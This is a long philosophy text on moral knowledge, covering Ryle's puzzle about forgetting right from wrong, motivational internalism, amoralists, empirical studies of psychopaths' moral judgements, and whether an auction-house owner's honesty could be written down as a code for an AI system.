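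Ryle could ask what Irene still cares about. He described moral learning as coming to take things like telling the truth seriously. Irene doesn't seem to take the other woman's privacy seriously, or she wouldn't need to ask. She wants only to do whatever turns out to be right. Doyle mentions Michael Smith's complaint that a person whose only motive is to avoid wrongdoing as such makes a fetish of rules. On this view, Irene has lost both the knowledge and the kind of caring that matters.

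That may be true of Irene, but it weakens Ryle's argument, which depends on forgetting and ceasing to care being different kinds of loss. If she stopped caring about privacy because she forgot that it matters, then forgetting can take away the caring too. Doyle finds an argument similar to Ryle's in Aquinas, who said that forgetfulness does not directly take away practical wisdom, because practical wisdom involves appetite as well as knowledge. Aquinas's claim still allows forgetfulness to take away practical wisdom indirectly, as may have happened with Irene.

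### Saying that one has forgotten

McGrath thinks that people can forget moral truths, and that the only absurdity is in saying that one has. Her reason is a general working hypothesis that people can acquire moral knowledge in any of the ways they acquire ordinary empirical knowledge, and that their efforts to preserve it can fail in all the same ways (quoted in Phillips 2020, a review of her later book *Moral Knowledge*).

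Some announcements of forgetting are absurd for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. Anyone who says "I have forgotten that Turin is in Italy" shows that he remembers it, and the same is true of "I have forgotten that torture is wrong." Ryle's example avoids this problem, because someone who says that he has forgotten the difference between right and wrong doesn't say what the difference is. But he could rarely say this sincerely, because a person who has lost his moral judgement usually holds his new, worse opinions as firmly as he held the old ones. Unlike someone who tries to recall a date and can't, he doesn't notice anything missing, so he has no reason to report a loss.

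This can't be the whole explanation, because the oddity remains when one person speaks about another. "She has forgotten that Turin is in Italy" is an ordinary remark about an elderly aunt, but "She has forgotten that torture is wrong" is not.

The difference between right and wrong might be too basic to forget. "I used to know the difference between true and false, but I have forgotten it" is at least as absurd as Ryle's example, and its absurdity seems to have nothing to do with caring. *Can education be moral?* (Midgley, 1996) discusses a British Education Secretary who called on schools in 1994 to teach children the difference between right and wrong. Midgley points out that this probably didn't mean explaining the difference to children who had no idea it existed. Forgetting it in that literal sense would mean forgetting that anything is right or wrong at all. The comparison with truth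 is imperfect, though, because someone who couldn't tell true from false could hardly make a statement, whereas someone with no idea of right and wrong could still state facts, such as when the trains run.

Adam Bugeja gave a more radical explanation in 2016, which *The Puzzle of Moral Memory* (2020) describes as non-cognitivist. Non-cognitivists think that to judge torture wrong is to have an attitude such as disapproval rather than to believe a truth. That would explain the puzzle, since people stop disapproving of things but don't forget their disapproval as they forget a date. *The Puzzle of Moral Memory* argues that philosophers who think moral judgements are beliefs can give a similar explanation. They could say, for example, that such beliefs bring disapproval with them. The paper also presents a counterexample to both explanations and tentatively favours another, based on how the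 practical side of moral attitudes is connected with a person's character. If that is right, the puzzle gives no special support to non-cognitivism.

### What people do forget

People often forget particular duties. Nora might forget that she promised Frank a lift while still knowing that people should keep their promises. Frank may blame her anyway. *Responsibility for forgetting* (Murray, Murray and colleagues, 2019) reports a series of studies in which people held others responsible for some of their forgetfulness. These judgements were affected by how much stress the forgetful person was under, but not by how much she showed she cared about doing the thing. So taking forgetting as a sign of not caring doesn't seem to be the only reason people blame the forgetful. This fits Ryle's view that forgetting and not caring are different, though it doesn't support his claim about moral knowledge.

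Ryle has more difficulty explaining cases in which someone seems to have forgotten a moral lesson they once learnt. As a young doctor, Simon told a woman's sons that she was dying before he told her, and she found out from their faces. He thought about it for weeks and decided that patients should hear such news first unless they ask otherwise. He then spent twenty years in a laboratory. In his first month back on a ward, he told a husband about his wife's scan before telling her. That evening he came across an old letter in which he had described the woman and her sons, and he said, "I knew that, and I forgot it."

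Simon's remark is not absurd, and he never stopped caring about his patients. Ryle could say that Simon forgot only a rule of medical practice. But Simon had learnt something about what a doctor owes a dying woman, which is surely a moral truth if there are any. So Ryle's claim applies at most to the difference between right and wrong in general, not to each thing that a person knows to be wrong.

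Doyle tries to extend the claim to single truths. In one case, a shopper reaches for a steak and suddenly remembers that eating meat is wrong. He can't remember why he thought so or think of any reasons now, and he has no particular feelings about it, but he trusts his memory and looks for something else. Nobody would find it odd if he had remembered a friend's birthday in this way. Doyle thinks the shopper is as badly placed as people like Eleanor, who took her friend's word that eating meat is wrong, even if he once thought the question through very well.

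To explain this, Doyle relies on motivational internalism, the view that whoever sincerely judges an act wrong is thereby motivated, at least somewhat, not to do it. Doyle treats this as a claim about what we count as a moral belief, and borrows an analogy from Jon Tresan. The Earth could exist without the sun, but it wouldn't count as a planet unless it orbited a star. Similarly, the shopper's belief can exist without caring, but then it isn't a genuine moral belief. Doyle concludes that people can forget and remember beliefs they hold without caring, but can't lose genuine moral knowledge by forgetting.

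The analogy suggests an answer to Doyle, which is the same as McGrath's objection to Ryle. The Earth would stop being a planet if it lost the sun, but also if something blew it up. Similarly, if genuine moral knowledge is a belief together with some caring, a person can lose it by losing the belief, as Simon did.

Ryle's distinction works better for some effects of dementia. Mr Hall no longer knows his daughter's name, but he gets up to give her his chair, and it upsets him when another resident cries. Mr Price, a retired magistrate, remembers names well, but he has started pocketing sweets in shops, and he laughed when his wife cut her hand. His family say that he has changed, and it would be odd to say that he had forgotten not to laugh. They might well tell the shopkeeper that he forgets to pay, though, and they are probably right if he is mortified when reminded and gets out his wallet.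 If he understands perfectly well and shrugs, forgetting does not explain why he didn't pay.

### Virtue without knowledge

In "Can Virtue Be Taught?" (1972), Ryle asked why there are swimming coaches but no professional teachers of virtue. According to Dougherty, Ryle's answer again depends on caring. Children learn what matters partly from their parents' tone of voice, which is quite different when they reprimand cruelty than when they complain about a lost glove. But Ryle thought nobody could set such an example in order to improve someone. A father who displays indignation for his son's benefit is only pretending to be indignant. So people can learn to care even though nobody can deliberately teach them to.

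This is too strict. A father who is really angry with a boy for throwing stones at a cat may say so aloud only because his son is listening, and he still isn't pretending. It would be harder for a professional, who would have to be sincerely angry at a scheduled time each week.

The same paper is confusing about whether caring is knowledge. Ryle mocked the idea that a person is like a department store, with separate departments for intellect, will and feelings, and lessons delivered only to the intellect. He implied that the will and the feelings can know things too, which should have made him more confident that virtue is knowledge. Yet he concluded that virtue "does not very comfortably wear the label of 'knowledge' at all". He said that someone who learns to be honourable becomes a certain sort of person, and only derivatively knows anything. Dougherty thinks nothing in the paper resolves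 this tension. Either Ryle put the earlier point carelessly, or he was still as undecided as he had been for most of his career.

Ryle denied that caring is knowledge, apparently because people can forget skills but can't forget what they care about. In 1958 he had explained the same fact by saying that moral knowledge is an unusual kind of knowledge. The fact alone doesn't show which view is right, and his later conclusion also requires assuming that people can forget whatever they know. That assumption is doubtful. It would be absurd for a woman to say she had forgotten that she exists, but nobody infers from this that she doesn't know she exists.

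Dougherty suggests that caring might itself be a skill, a further possibility that philosophers who regard virtue as a skill have hardly explored. This would remove the contrast that made Ryle give up his early view. But people can have a skill and decide not to use it, and it is hard to see how someone could still care about their father while deciding not to care about him for an evening.

### Knowing to

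The idea that moral knowledge moves people to act is much older than Ryle. Yong Huang, in *Is There Something More Than Knowing-how and Knowing-that?*, finds it in Wang Yangming, a Confucian philosopher who died in 1529. Wang called moral knowledge *liangzhi*, literally "good knowledge", and compared having it to noticing a bad smell. People dislike a foul smell as soon as they notice it, without having to decide to. Wang thought that someone who really knows what is good already wants to do it in the same way.

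Huang applies this to loving one's parents. A son may know that he ought to love them, and know how to, for instance by keeping them warm in winter and cool in summer, and still not love them. Gordon is a bit like this son. He knows that he ought to visit his father and how to do it well, but he hardly ever goes. If he had *liangzhi*, he would take pleasure in going and be pained when he didn't. Huang concludes that moral knowledge includes an inclination to act as well as knowing-that and knowing-how.

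In the discussion of Huang's post, one reader suggested calling this "knowing to", and Huang welcomed the name as long as it included the inclination. Another reader worried that knowing to do something might be just knowing that one ought to do it. English usage supports this worry, since one can say without contradiction that Ben knows to take his hat off in church but won't. Huang replied that an inclination can be outweighed. Ben may be inclined to take his hat off but more strongly inclined to annoy the vicar. But people would also say that Ben knows to take it off if he had no inclination to do so. "Knowing to" is therefore a convenient name for what Huang describes, but the English phrase is not evidence that such a kind of knowledge exists.

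Wang described people like Gordon in two ways. He said that anyone who knows and doesn't act doesn't really know, and also that such people's good knowledge has become clouded and they haven't made the effort to recover it. On the second description, Gordon still has his moral knowledge and could recover it, much as one recalls a forgotten name. That is surprisingly close to saying that he has forgotten it.

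It makes sense to say that somebody no longer knows the difference between right and wrong, and Mr Price's wife might say it of him. Ryle's puzzle therefore shows only that "forget" is usually the wrong word for how people lose moral knowledge, not that they can't lose it. The word suits cases like Simon's, where an old letter was enough to remind him, but Mr Price's family could remind him all day without making him care.

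An intellectualist can accept all of this. She can say that knowing right from wrong is knowing a great many truths, that people who know them usually care as well, and that we seldom speak of forgetting the difference because people usually stop caring before they forget the truths. To show that caring is part of the knowledge rather than something that usually accompanies it, Ryle would need an example of someone who still knows all these truths, no longer cares at all, and clearly doesn't know right from wrong.

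## Whether amoralists and psychopaths have moral knowledge

Conrad keeps his dog chained up in a yard with no shade. A new neighbor tells him that this is wrong because the dog must be hungry. Conrad replies that he feeds the dog well, and that chaining it there is wrong because it is alone all day and can't get out of the sun. He means what he says, but he isn't ashamed and feels no inclination to unchain the dog.

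Conrad is an amoralist, a person who makes moral judgements but is not moved by them at all. If moral knowledge is knowledge of truths, he seems to have as much of it as other people, and perhaps more. If it includes caring, as Ryle came to think, or a disposition to behave well, Conrad doesn't have it.

Some philosophers think nobody could be like Conrad. Like Doyle, they accept motivational internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motive with it. Externalists deny this because they think motivation requires a further desire, which a person might lack. The disagreement arises because three claims about Conrad can't all be true.

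1. Conrad sincerely judges that it is wrong to chain up the dog.
2. Whoever sincerely judges an act wrong is moved, at least somewhat, not to do it.
3. Nothing moves Conrad, even slightly, not to chain up the dog.

An externalist rejects the second claim. An internalist could reject the third and say that Conrad has a motive too weak for anyone, including him, to notice. But if internalists can always suppose a hidden motive, it is hard to see what could count against their view. Most of them therefore deny that Conrad really judges the act wrong.

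Internalism is a claim about moral judgment, whereas Ryle's claim was about moral knowledge. If Conrad doesn't judge that the act is wrong, he presumably doesn't know that it is. But if he does judge it wrong, Ryle can still say that he knows it only academically. One intellectualist might say that Conrad knows the truth and ignores it, and another that nobody can grasp such a truth without caring about it.

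### What Conrad means by "wrong"

An atheist may say that it is a sin to eat meat on Good Friday, and mean only that Catholics think so. R. M. Hare, in *The Language of Morals* (1952), called this an inverted-commas use of a moral word, in which the speaker reports what others call wrong without judging it wrong himself. Hare believed that anyone who sincerely judges that he ought to do something accepts a command to do it, and that anyone who really accepts a command obeys it when he can. On this view, Conrad can only be reporting other people's opinions.

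There are certainly people like this. A company director may say that it would be wrong to cut the pensions, and mean that the newspapers would attack him. But in the 1980s David Brink argued that an amoralist may regard something as a real moral demand, not just a conventional one, and still be unmoved. Suppose everybody else in Conrad's village chains up dogs and thinks nothing of it, and Conrad worked out for himself that it is wrong before his neighbour arrived. Then when he says it is wrong, he can't be reporting what the village calls wrong.

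Hare might answer that Conrad is reporting what the villagers would call wrong if they applied their own principles consistently. That is possible, but Conrad is now applying principles to new cases, noticing other people's mistakes and giving better reasons than they do. It is hard to think of anything else people do when they make moral judgements, apart from caring.

Michael Smith gave internalists a better reply in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He thinks that amoralists try to make moral judgements and fail, rather than that they are talking about other people's opinions. To explain how, he imagines a woman blind from birth who has a machine that lets her feel the colours of things through her skin. She calls tomatoes red and grass green as reliably as anybody else. Some philosophers would say that she has mastered colour words, and others that nobody has fully mastered them without having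 had the right visual experiences. Her reliability can't settle this, since both sides accept it. Similarly, externalists can't prove that Conrad makes moral judgements by pointing out that he applies the word "wrong" to things that are wrong.

Smith's comparison doesn't beg the question if he uses it only to make this point. But it gives no reason to believe that Conrad fails to make moral judgements. To show that, Smith would have to add that being moved is as important to judging an act wrong as seeing is to judging a thing red, which is just what externalists deny. The blind woman seems to lack something because she doesn't know what red looks like. It is much less clear that Conrad has anything more to learn about chaining up dogs.

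The comparison also makes it harder to deny that Conrad has moral knowledge. When the blind woman tells her husband that the red jumper is the one on the left, she knows that it is. Whatever she has missed doesn't stop her from knowing which things are red. By the same reasoning, Conrad could miss something important about wrongness and still know that he is wronging the dog.

An internalist can answer that the machine works only because sighted people built it to agree with them. If nobody had ever been able to see, nobody would have had words for colours. Likewise, Conrad may be able to judge things wrong only because he learnt the word from people who are moved by wrongness. This is plausible. If explorers met a tribe with a word that had never discouraged anybody from doing anything, they would be rash to translate it as "wrong". But this kind of internalism requires only that most people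 are moved, so it lets Conrad judge, and know, that he is doing wrong even if he isn't moved himself.

### Who has to prove what

In a 1999 example from Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, Virginia has risked her social position to help a stranger suffering political persecution. She meets Patrick, who could help another such stranger at no apparent risk, and urges him to do it. Patrick says he doesn't want to concern himself with strangers. When she tells him that he has a moral obligation to help, he agrees, but he can't be bothered. She points out that he would lose almost nothing by helping. He replies that this isn't the issue, and he never shows any regret.

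Patrick may believe he has an obligation and not care, or he may be humouring Virginia to get rid of her. Svavarsdóttir thinks we should choose between these explanations as we would for anything else a person does, by finding out more about him. Anyone who wants to rule out the first explanation beforehand has to give a reason, and she doesn't think finding it inconceivable is enough.

This seems fair, because internalists have to assume that being unmoved is enough to show that a man doesn't mean what he says, even if he reasons well, applies the judgement to new cases and has nobody to impress. Externalists have to assume less about Patrick, but they need to explain why moral judgements so regularly move people who aren't like him.

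Smith argued that externalists can't explain well why people's motivation changes when their moral judgments do. In his example, a friend persuades someone that she has been wrong about which party to vote for, and she at once wants to vote for the other one. Externalists have to say that she wanted all along to do whatever is right. Smith calls this motive a fetish, and he thinks that good people care about things like justice and their friends' welfare instead.

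A good person could care about both. Nora wants Frank to get to his brother's, and she also wants to do right by people, which is why she listens when somebody tells her she has been unfair. In any case, Smith's argument is about good and strong-willed people. If their motives follow their judgements because they are good, we can explain why Conrad's don't by the fact that he isn't good.

Smith accepts only a weaker kind of internalism, on which someone who judges an act wrong is either moved not to do it or irrational. He allows for people whose depression has left them with no desire to do what they think they should. An internalist could try to treat Conrad the same way, but Conrad is cheerful, runs his business efficiently and is good at getting what he wants. To call him irrational, the internalist needs a separate argument that everyone has a reason to be kind to dogs, whatever they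 want. Smith believes there are such reasons, but many philosophers don't.

So Conrad seems possible, but it doesn't follow that he is the example Ryle needed, of someone who knows all the relevant truths, doesn't care, and clearly doesn't know right from wrong. His neighbour is likely to tell her friends that he knows perfectly well it is wrong, and that this makes it worse.

### Telling moral rules from other rules

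Some philosophers have hoped to replace Conrad and Patrick with real people. Psychopaths are an obvious choice, since they often talk sensibly about right and wrong but behave terribly. Clinicians usually identify them with the psychologist Robert Hare's checklist. They interview a person, read their records, and score them on things like shallow emotions, lack of remorse, impulsiveness and criminal history.

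In 1995 the psychologist James Blair used a test designed for children to find out whether psychopaths distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. People who draw this distinction think that permission can make it acceptable to break a conventional rule but not a moral one. Even three-year-olds think that if the teacher allows it, talking in class is fine but pulling somebody's hair is still not fine, as Neil Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014).

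Blair gave the test to a small group of men in secure psychiatric hospitals. Because psychopaths lack empathy, he expected them to treat moral rules as conventional and say that hitting people would be all right if somebody in charge allowed it. The psychopaths did fail to distinguish the two kinds of rule, but they tended to treat conventional rules as moral, saying that nothing on the list was acceptable, whoever allowed it.

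Blair suggested that the psychopaths wanted to show that they had learnt the rules. Men who hope to leave a secure hospital have good reason to sound strict. If Blair is right, the results are evidence of what these men thought would impress a psychologist, but very little evidence of whether they knew why hitting someone is worse than talking in class. However, Blair also found that they seldom mentioned the victim when they explained why an act was wrong. Men trying to impress a psychologist should have mentioned victims often, so this finding fits the idea that they were missing something.

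Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl changed the test to remove the incentive to sound strict. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), they made 109 prisoners, some much more psychopathic than others, sort acts into moral and conventional wrongs, so the prisoners gained nothing by condemning every act equally. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the prisoners did, but IQ and scores on some narrower parts of the checklist helped to predict it. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

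This is a better test than Blair's, on a much larger group, and it removes the incentive to exaggerate. But a prisoner could have passed it by thinking about what most people would say, just as the atheist knows what Catholics call a sin, so passing doesn't show that the prisoner himself judges anything wrong.

*Beyond Trolleyology*, a later review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that tested whether more psychopathic people are mistaken about what society accepts or know what it accepts but have different standards. Researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found various acts acceptable, and others whether society would find them acceptable. If more psychopathic workers were simply mistaken about what society accepts, their answers should have differed from other workers' answers equally on both questions. If they knew what society accepts but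 had different standards, their answers should have differed only on the personal question. The results suggested that both explanations were partly true. These workers weren't diagnosed psychopaths, so the result should be applied to prisoners with caution, but the study comes close to testing Hare's distinction directly.

### Dilemmas about killing

*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser 2010) states its conclusion in its title. The study compared 14 psychopaths with 23 other offenders from the same Dutch forensic hospital and 35 healthy men. Each man read 21 dilemmas and said whether he would do the act described. In some, he could save several people by acting remotely, such as by diverting a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. Others required a more direct act, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

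The psychopaths, the other offenders and the healthy men all approved of the remote acts more often than the direct ones, and the psychopaths' answers didn't differ significantly from the other groups'. A standard stress test raised levels of the hormone cortisol in the other offenders and the healthy men, but not significantly in the psychopaths. Cima and colleagues inferred that people can judge moral dilemmas normally without normal emotions, and that psychopaths understand right and wrong but don't care about them.

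They had too few psychopaths to establish this. In 4 of the 11 dilemmas about harming one person for the sake of others, the psychopaths approved more often, by between 20 and 40 per cent, and a larger study might have shown that this wasn't chance. They also asked people whether they would do the harm, but whether it would be wrong is the more relevant question here. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, a 2013 study of 102 French students, found that those with more psychopathic traits differed in what they said they would do but not in what they judged acceptable.

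To check whether the psychopaths were lying, Cima and colleagues asked everyone directly how important it is to do things like keep a promise to a friend or not steal. The psychopaths scored 276 on average, against 286 for the healthy men, which isn't a significant difference. But a psychopath willing to lie about the trolley would presumably be willing to lie about promises too, and would find it easier.

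A deeper problem with using the dilemmas to test moral knowledge is that thoughtful people disagree about the answers. In one dilemma, soldiers will find and kill everyone in a hiding place unless somebody smothers a crying baby. A utilitarian who cares deeply about everyone there may think that the baby must die. If psychopaths gave this answer more often than other people, it wouldn't prove that they knew less about right and wrong.

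### Putting the studies together

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies, including Cima's, with 4,376 participants in total. Some used dilemmas like these, and others tested the kinds of reasons that people gave or preferred. People who were more psychopathic tended to give slightly more unusual answers. The correlation was .14, which means that differences in psychopathy account for about 2 per cent of the variation in answers. The true correlation probably lies between .06 and .22.

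Even this may be too high, because the correlation was .18 in published studies and only .03 in unpublished ones. It was .16 for dilemmas, but the psychologists had counted the utilitarian answer as the unusual one. It was .10 for moral reasoning, where it is easier to say that some answers are better than others, and that result could be due to chance.

Marshall and colleagues concluded that psychopaths don't have a pronounced, general moral deficit. This is reasonable, although most of the samples were students or members of the public, few of whom can have been psychopaths. The studies of offenders didn't give clearly different results, but there were only a few of them. The analysis also left out the test that Blair and Aharoni used. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths reached a similar conclusion in a 2020 review.

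An average near zero can hide differences that cancel each other out. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of offenders, found that total psychopathy scores were unrelated to decisions about dilemmas, but particular psychopathic traits were related to them in opposite ways. Age may matter too. According to SPSP, an organisation of personality and social psychologists, researchers found a wider range of abnormal moral reasoning in juvenile offenders than in adults with psychopathic traits. The adults may have come to understand morality better or may only have learnt what to say, and nobody can tell which from their questionnaire answers.

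Marshall and colleagues also analysed questionnaires about which concerns matter when people decide whether something is right or wrong. More psychopathic people gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −.26) and fairness (−.17). In *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011) had found the same pattern in 222 male offenders. These results look like clearer evidence of a difference, but they are hard to interpret. A man who says that suffering isn't very relevant to right and wrong may have a false belief about morality, or he may just be telling us how little suffering bothers him.

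The best evidence that psychopaths lack some moral knowledge concerns their judgements about causing fear. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, suspected that earlier studies had asked about the wrong kind of harm. In three studies, they found that psychopathy affected people's judgements about frightening others but hardly affected their judgements about injuring them. One psychopathic sex offender, asked in prison why he had no empathy for his victims, said he had been frightened himself, "and it wasn't unpleasant".

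An intellectualist can easily explain this man, who doesn't know how bad fear is for most people and so doesn't know one of the truths that make it wrong to frighten them. Telling him may not help much, because he can't draw on his own experience to understand what he hears. But if this is his problem, he differs from Conrad, who knew exactly why the dog was suffering.

### Losing concern in adulthood

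People who lose their concern for others through brain damage may resemble Conrad more closely. In the 1980s neurologists described a patient known as EVR, a successful accountant until surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain. Afterwards he lost jobs, went bankrupt and divorced twice, and he could spend hours deciding where to have dinner. His intelligence was undamaged, and when psychologists later gave him moral problems, he reasoned about them as well as most adults.

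In 2003 the philosopher Adina Roskies argued that such patients are counterexamples to internalism. They learnt moral words normally before their injuries, and they still use those words correctly and reason well about right and wrong. Yet their judgements often don't seem to move them. When they see disturbing pictures, their skin doesn't show the usual signs of emotion, which Roskies takes as further evidence that they lack the motive.

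Smith's comparison with colour supports her view here. A woman who loses her sight at forty hasn't forgotten what "red" means, and nobody would say she only tries to make colour judgements. If EVR once judged things to be wrong in the ordinary way, it is hard to believe that an operation left him with all his opinions but unable to mean them. An internalist might reply that EVR now uses moral words in inverted commas, to report what he used to think, as a lapsed Catholic can still list the mortal sins. But a lapsed Catholic says he no longer believes in sin, and EVR said nothing comparable.

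Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine made a better objection in 2008. The tests show only that the patients can judge what somebody else should do in an imaginary situation. A patient who is about to let his family down may not think, at that moment, that he ought not to. Perhaps he would have acted better if the thought had occurred to him. If so, he resembles Nora when she fails to notice that she has made a promise.

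It is also unclear whether EVR's problem was specifically moral. He couldn't choose a restaurant, which doesn't show indifference to other people. He seems to have had trouble acting on his judgements about anything, including his own interests. Smith could therefore call him irrational and keep the weaker kind of internalism. Someone who shows no skin response may also still have a motive, just as a nurse who no longer reacts to the sight of blood may still hurry to stop the bleeding.

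The patients' judgements may not be entirely normal either. Cima and colleagues report that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (the lower middle part of the front of the brain) are more willing than others to approve of acts like pushing the man off the footbridge. So emotion may affect some moral judgements and not others. People who suffered frontal damage as babies seem to do worse. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults with such injuries who behaved badly and reasoned poorly about moral problems. Two cases are limited evidence, but the contrast with patients injured later suggests that a person may need certain feelings to learn right from wrong, even if he can later lose them and still remember most of what he learnt.

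The comparison between EVR after his surgery and psychopaths is doubtful, so an argument about EVR cannot depend on it. Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, reviewed brain-imaging research and mostly found no relationship between psychopathy and that part of the brain.

### Whether psychopaths know and don't care

On the simplest interpretation, psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. In a 2002 study, Shaun Nichols told students about a psychopathic criminal called John, who hurts and kills people for their money and says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. Most of the students said that John understood that it was wrong. A survey can't show whether they were right, but their answers are some evidence that caring isn't part of what people ordinarily mean by understanding that something is wrong.

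Nichols also thinks that emotions normally help people tell moral rules from conventional ones, and that Blair's psychopaths failed to do so because of their emotional deficits. They could still know that hurting people is wrong, as Nichols and Manuel Vargas argued in 2007 in reply to Levy. A boy who thinks that talking in class is as serious as pulling hair is wrong about talking in class, but he may still know that he shouldn't pull hair.

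Levy had argued earlier that psychopaths lack the moral knowledge needed for moral responsibility. In *Psychopaths and blame*, Levy argues that they don't deserve full blame even if they know what morality requires, because it matters how they learnt it. Suppose a man learnt the rule against frightening people in the same way as the rule against walking on the grass in the park. When he threatens an old woman, he knows that he is breaking a rule, but he may have no idea what he is doing to her. Levy thinks his act is different from that of a normal person who threatens her knowing how terrible it is for her.

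This is persuasive about the man who didn't find fear unpleasant, but less so about a mugger who chooses the old woman because she will be too frightened to resist. He knows that she will give up her pension to make the fear stop, so he must know that she hates it. The swindler, too, understood Mr Ellis's loneliness well enough to exploit it for eight months. Perhaps neither of them feels what most people would feel on seeing such fear or loneliness. But Levy needs them to differ from most people in what they understand, and a difference in feeling doesn't establish that.

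In *Being a (A-)Moral Person and Caring about Morality*, Schramme (2014) starts from Ryle's claim that knowing the difference between right and wrong includes caring about it. He thinks the amoralists philosophers discuss reject the demands of morality, whereas psychopaths are incapable of taking those demands into account, or at least are seriously deficient in their ability to take a moral point of view.

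None of the studies of sorting or dilemmas could refute the part of this view that comes from Ryle. *Being Amoral*, a Metapsychology review of the book that contains Schramme's chapter, describes an argument by Sinnott-Armstrong that explains why. A single psychopath who made a moral judgement without being moved by it would refute the claim that moral judgements always happen to come with a motive. But someone who claims that nothing counts as a moral judgement unless it comes with a motive will say that the psychopath wasn't making one. Because this second claim is about what counts as a moral judgement, the studies can't support it either.

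Evidence could show whether psychopaths are incapable of caring or just don't care, but it would have to be evidence of another kind. According to the same review, existing research shows neither that psychopaths lack all moral motivation nor that they fully understand moral claims. A man who never apologises sincerely may be unable to, or may never have seen the point, and we can't tell which from his answers about runaway trolleys.

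Suppose psychologists asked several thousand psychopaths, who had no reason to lie, a thousand well-chosen moral questions, and the psychopaths answered as well as anyone else. This would refute the view that psychopaths can't tell which acts are wrong. An intellectualist would say that they know right from wrong. Schramme would say that they can sort acts correctly but still don't know right from wrong, and asking more questions wouldn't help settle the disagreement. If the psychopaths did badly instead, the intellectualist would say that they don't know some moral truths, and Schramme could say that they never cared enough to learn them.

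Knowing whether someone can correctly classify acts as right or wrong would still be useful for some purposes. When a court asks whether a man knew that what he was doing was wrong, it usually wants to know whether he could have classified his act as wrong. A mother deciding whether to leave her children with him for the weekend wants to know how he is likely to treat them.

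## Whether moral knowledge, or an AI's values, could be fully written down

Agnes ran an auction house in a small town for forty years, and even rival dealers trusted her. Her nephew Colin, who has taken over the business, wants an AI system to write the catalogue and answer buyers' questions as honestly as she did. He asks her to write down everything she knows about not deceiving people. She says nobody could do that. Colin replies that if she knows it, she can write it down, though it may take her all winter.

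They may both be right, because a text might contain everything Agnes knows in any of four senses.

1. It is a *record* if it describes every verdict she gives.
2. It is a *code* if it states a finite set of general principles that yield those verdicts.
3. It is a *lesson* if anyone who learns it thereby comes to know what she knows.
4. It is an *effective instruction* if a person or system that receives it acts on it.

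Suppose a clerk followed Agnes for forty years and wrote down every verdict she gave about what the principle "do not deceive" forbids. She judged, for example, that it would be wrong to call a chair "restored" when its back legs are new, but that she needn't mention the ugly colour of a vase, since anybody can see it. The clerk's notebook would be a complete record of her verdicts even if she had secretly decided each one by tossing a coin, but then no general principle would yield them.

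Suppose that one principle does yield them: never say anything about a lot that will leave a buyer with a false belief. Lewis, a new porter, memorizes this principle and believes it. When a buyer asks about a clock, Lewis says there has been a lot of interest in it, meaning that several people have stopped to laugh at it. It doesn't occur to him that the buyer will expect other bids. Lewis knows the principle, but he didn't learn from it how to tell when a remark will mislead a buyer.

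His cousin Rhona reads the same sentence and immediately sees what is wrong with the remark about the clock, and with a dozen others that Agnes never thought of. She makes all of them anyway, because they raise the price. She learned from the sentence which remarks deceive people, but it didn't work as an instruction. Anyone who thinks moral knowledge includes caring will deny that Rhona knows what Agnes knows, but she can tell honest remarks from dishonest ones.

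A text can also work as an instruction without teaching anything. For example, a filter that blocks every message containing the words "a lot of interest" would have stopped Lewis, even though such a filter has no understanding of deception.

### McDowell's case against a code

The best-known argument that morality can't be codified is in McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He thinks a kind person has something like a perceptual capacity for reliably recognizing what a situation requires of her. Being gentle with people's feelings isn't enough for kindness, because sometimes what matters is that one person has a right, not that another will be upset. A kind person must therefore also be sensitive to fairness. McDowell concludes that nobody can fully have one virtue without having them all.

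If he is right, Agnes can't write a code that covers only honesty. A widow once asked her not to tell anyone what a ring was worth. When the widow's son asked, Agnes said she would rather not discuss his mother's things, and he went away believing the ring was worthless. Whether she deceived him, and whether it was wrong, depends on what she owed the widow and what the son was entitled to know.

Like Wiggins, McDowell thinks any set of rules for behaving well will have exceptions. When applying a rule mechanically seems wrong to someone, he says, she hasn't necessarily changed her mind, because the rules may never have captured what she thought. For example, Agnes might write that one should always answer a buyer's question about repairs immediately. But if a man asked whether a doll had a new head while his small daughter was hugging it, Agnes would take him aside before answering.

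Colin can reply that she should add a clause about children. McDowell expects that she would soon need another, and experience supports him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* finds similar evidence elsewhere in philosophy, where brilliant people have spent their lives trying to state exact conditions for knowledge or truth without producing any that are widely accepted. This is some reason for doubt, but those philosophers were usually looking for something short, so their failure is little evidence of whether a code of ten thousand pages would work.

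McDowell also tries to explain why people feel sure there must be a code. They assume that nobody can apply a concept consistently without a formula. He answers with Wittgenstein's example of a pupil told to keep adding 2. The pupil writes what we expect up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008, and insists he is going on in the same way. Nothing he had written or said until then ruled this out. McDowell thinks we are confident that people won't behave like this pupil because we share a sense of what is similar to what, not because we have detected a mechanism inside them.

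Suppose Agnes and Colin disagree about whether the phrase "from a country house" is deceptive when the house was a bungalow. Agnes runs out of arguments and says, "But don't you see?" McDowell thinks she may be seeing something real that no formula captures. People who believe in formulas will think that either she could state the principle if she tried harder, or there is nothing to see and she is only deciding how to talk.

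McDowell's use of Wittgenstein removes one argument for a moral code without showing that no such code exists. "Add 2" is a good formula, and McDowell agrees that one can deduce the next number from it. The example of the pupil shows that even a perfect code can teach only readers who understand it as we do. To show that ethics has no code, McDowell still has to rely on his observation that moral rules keep giving the wrong answer in some cases.

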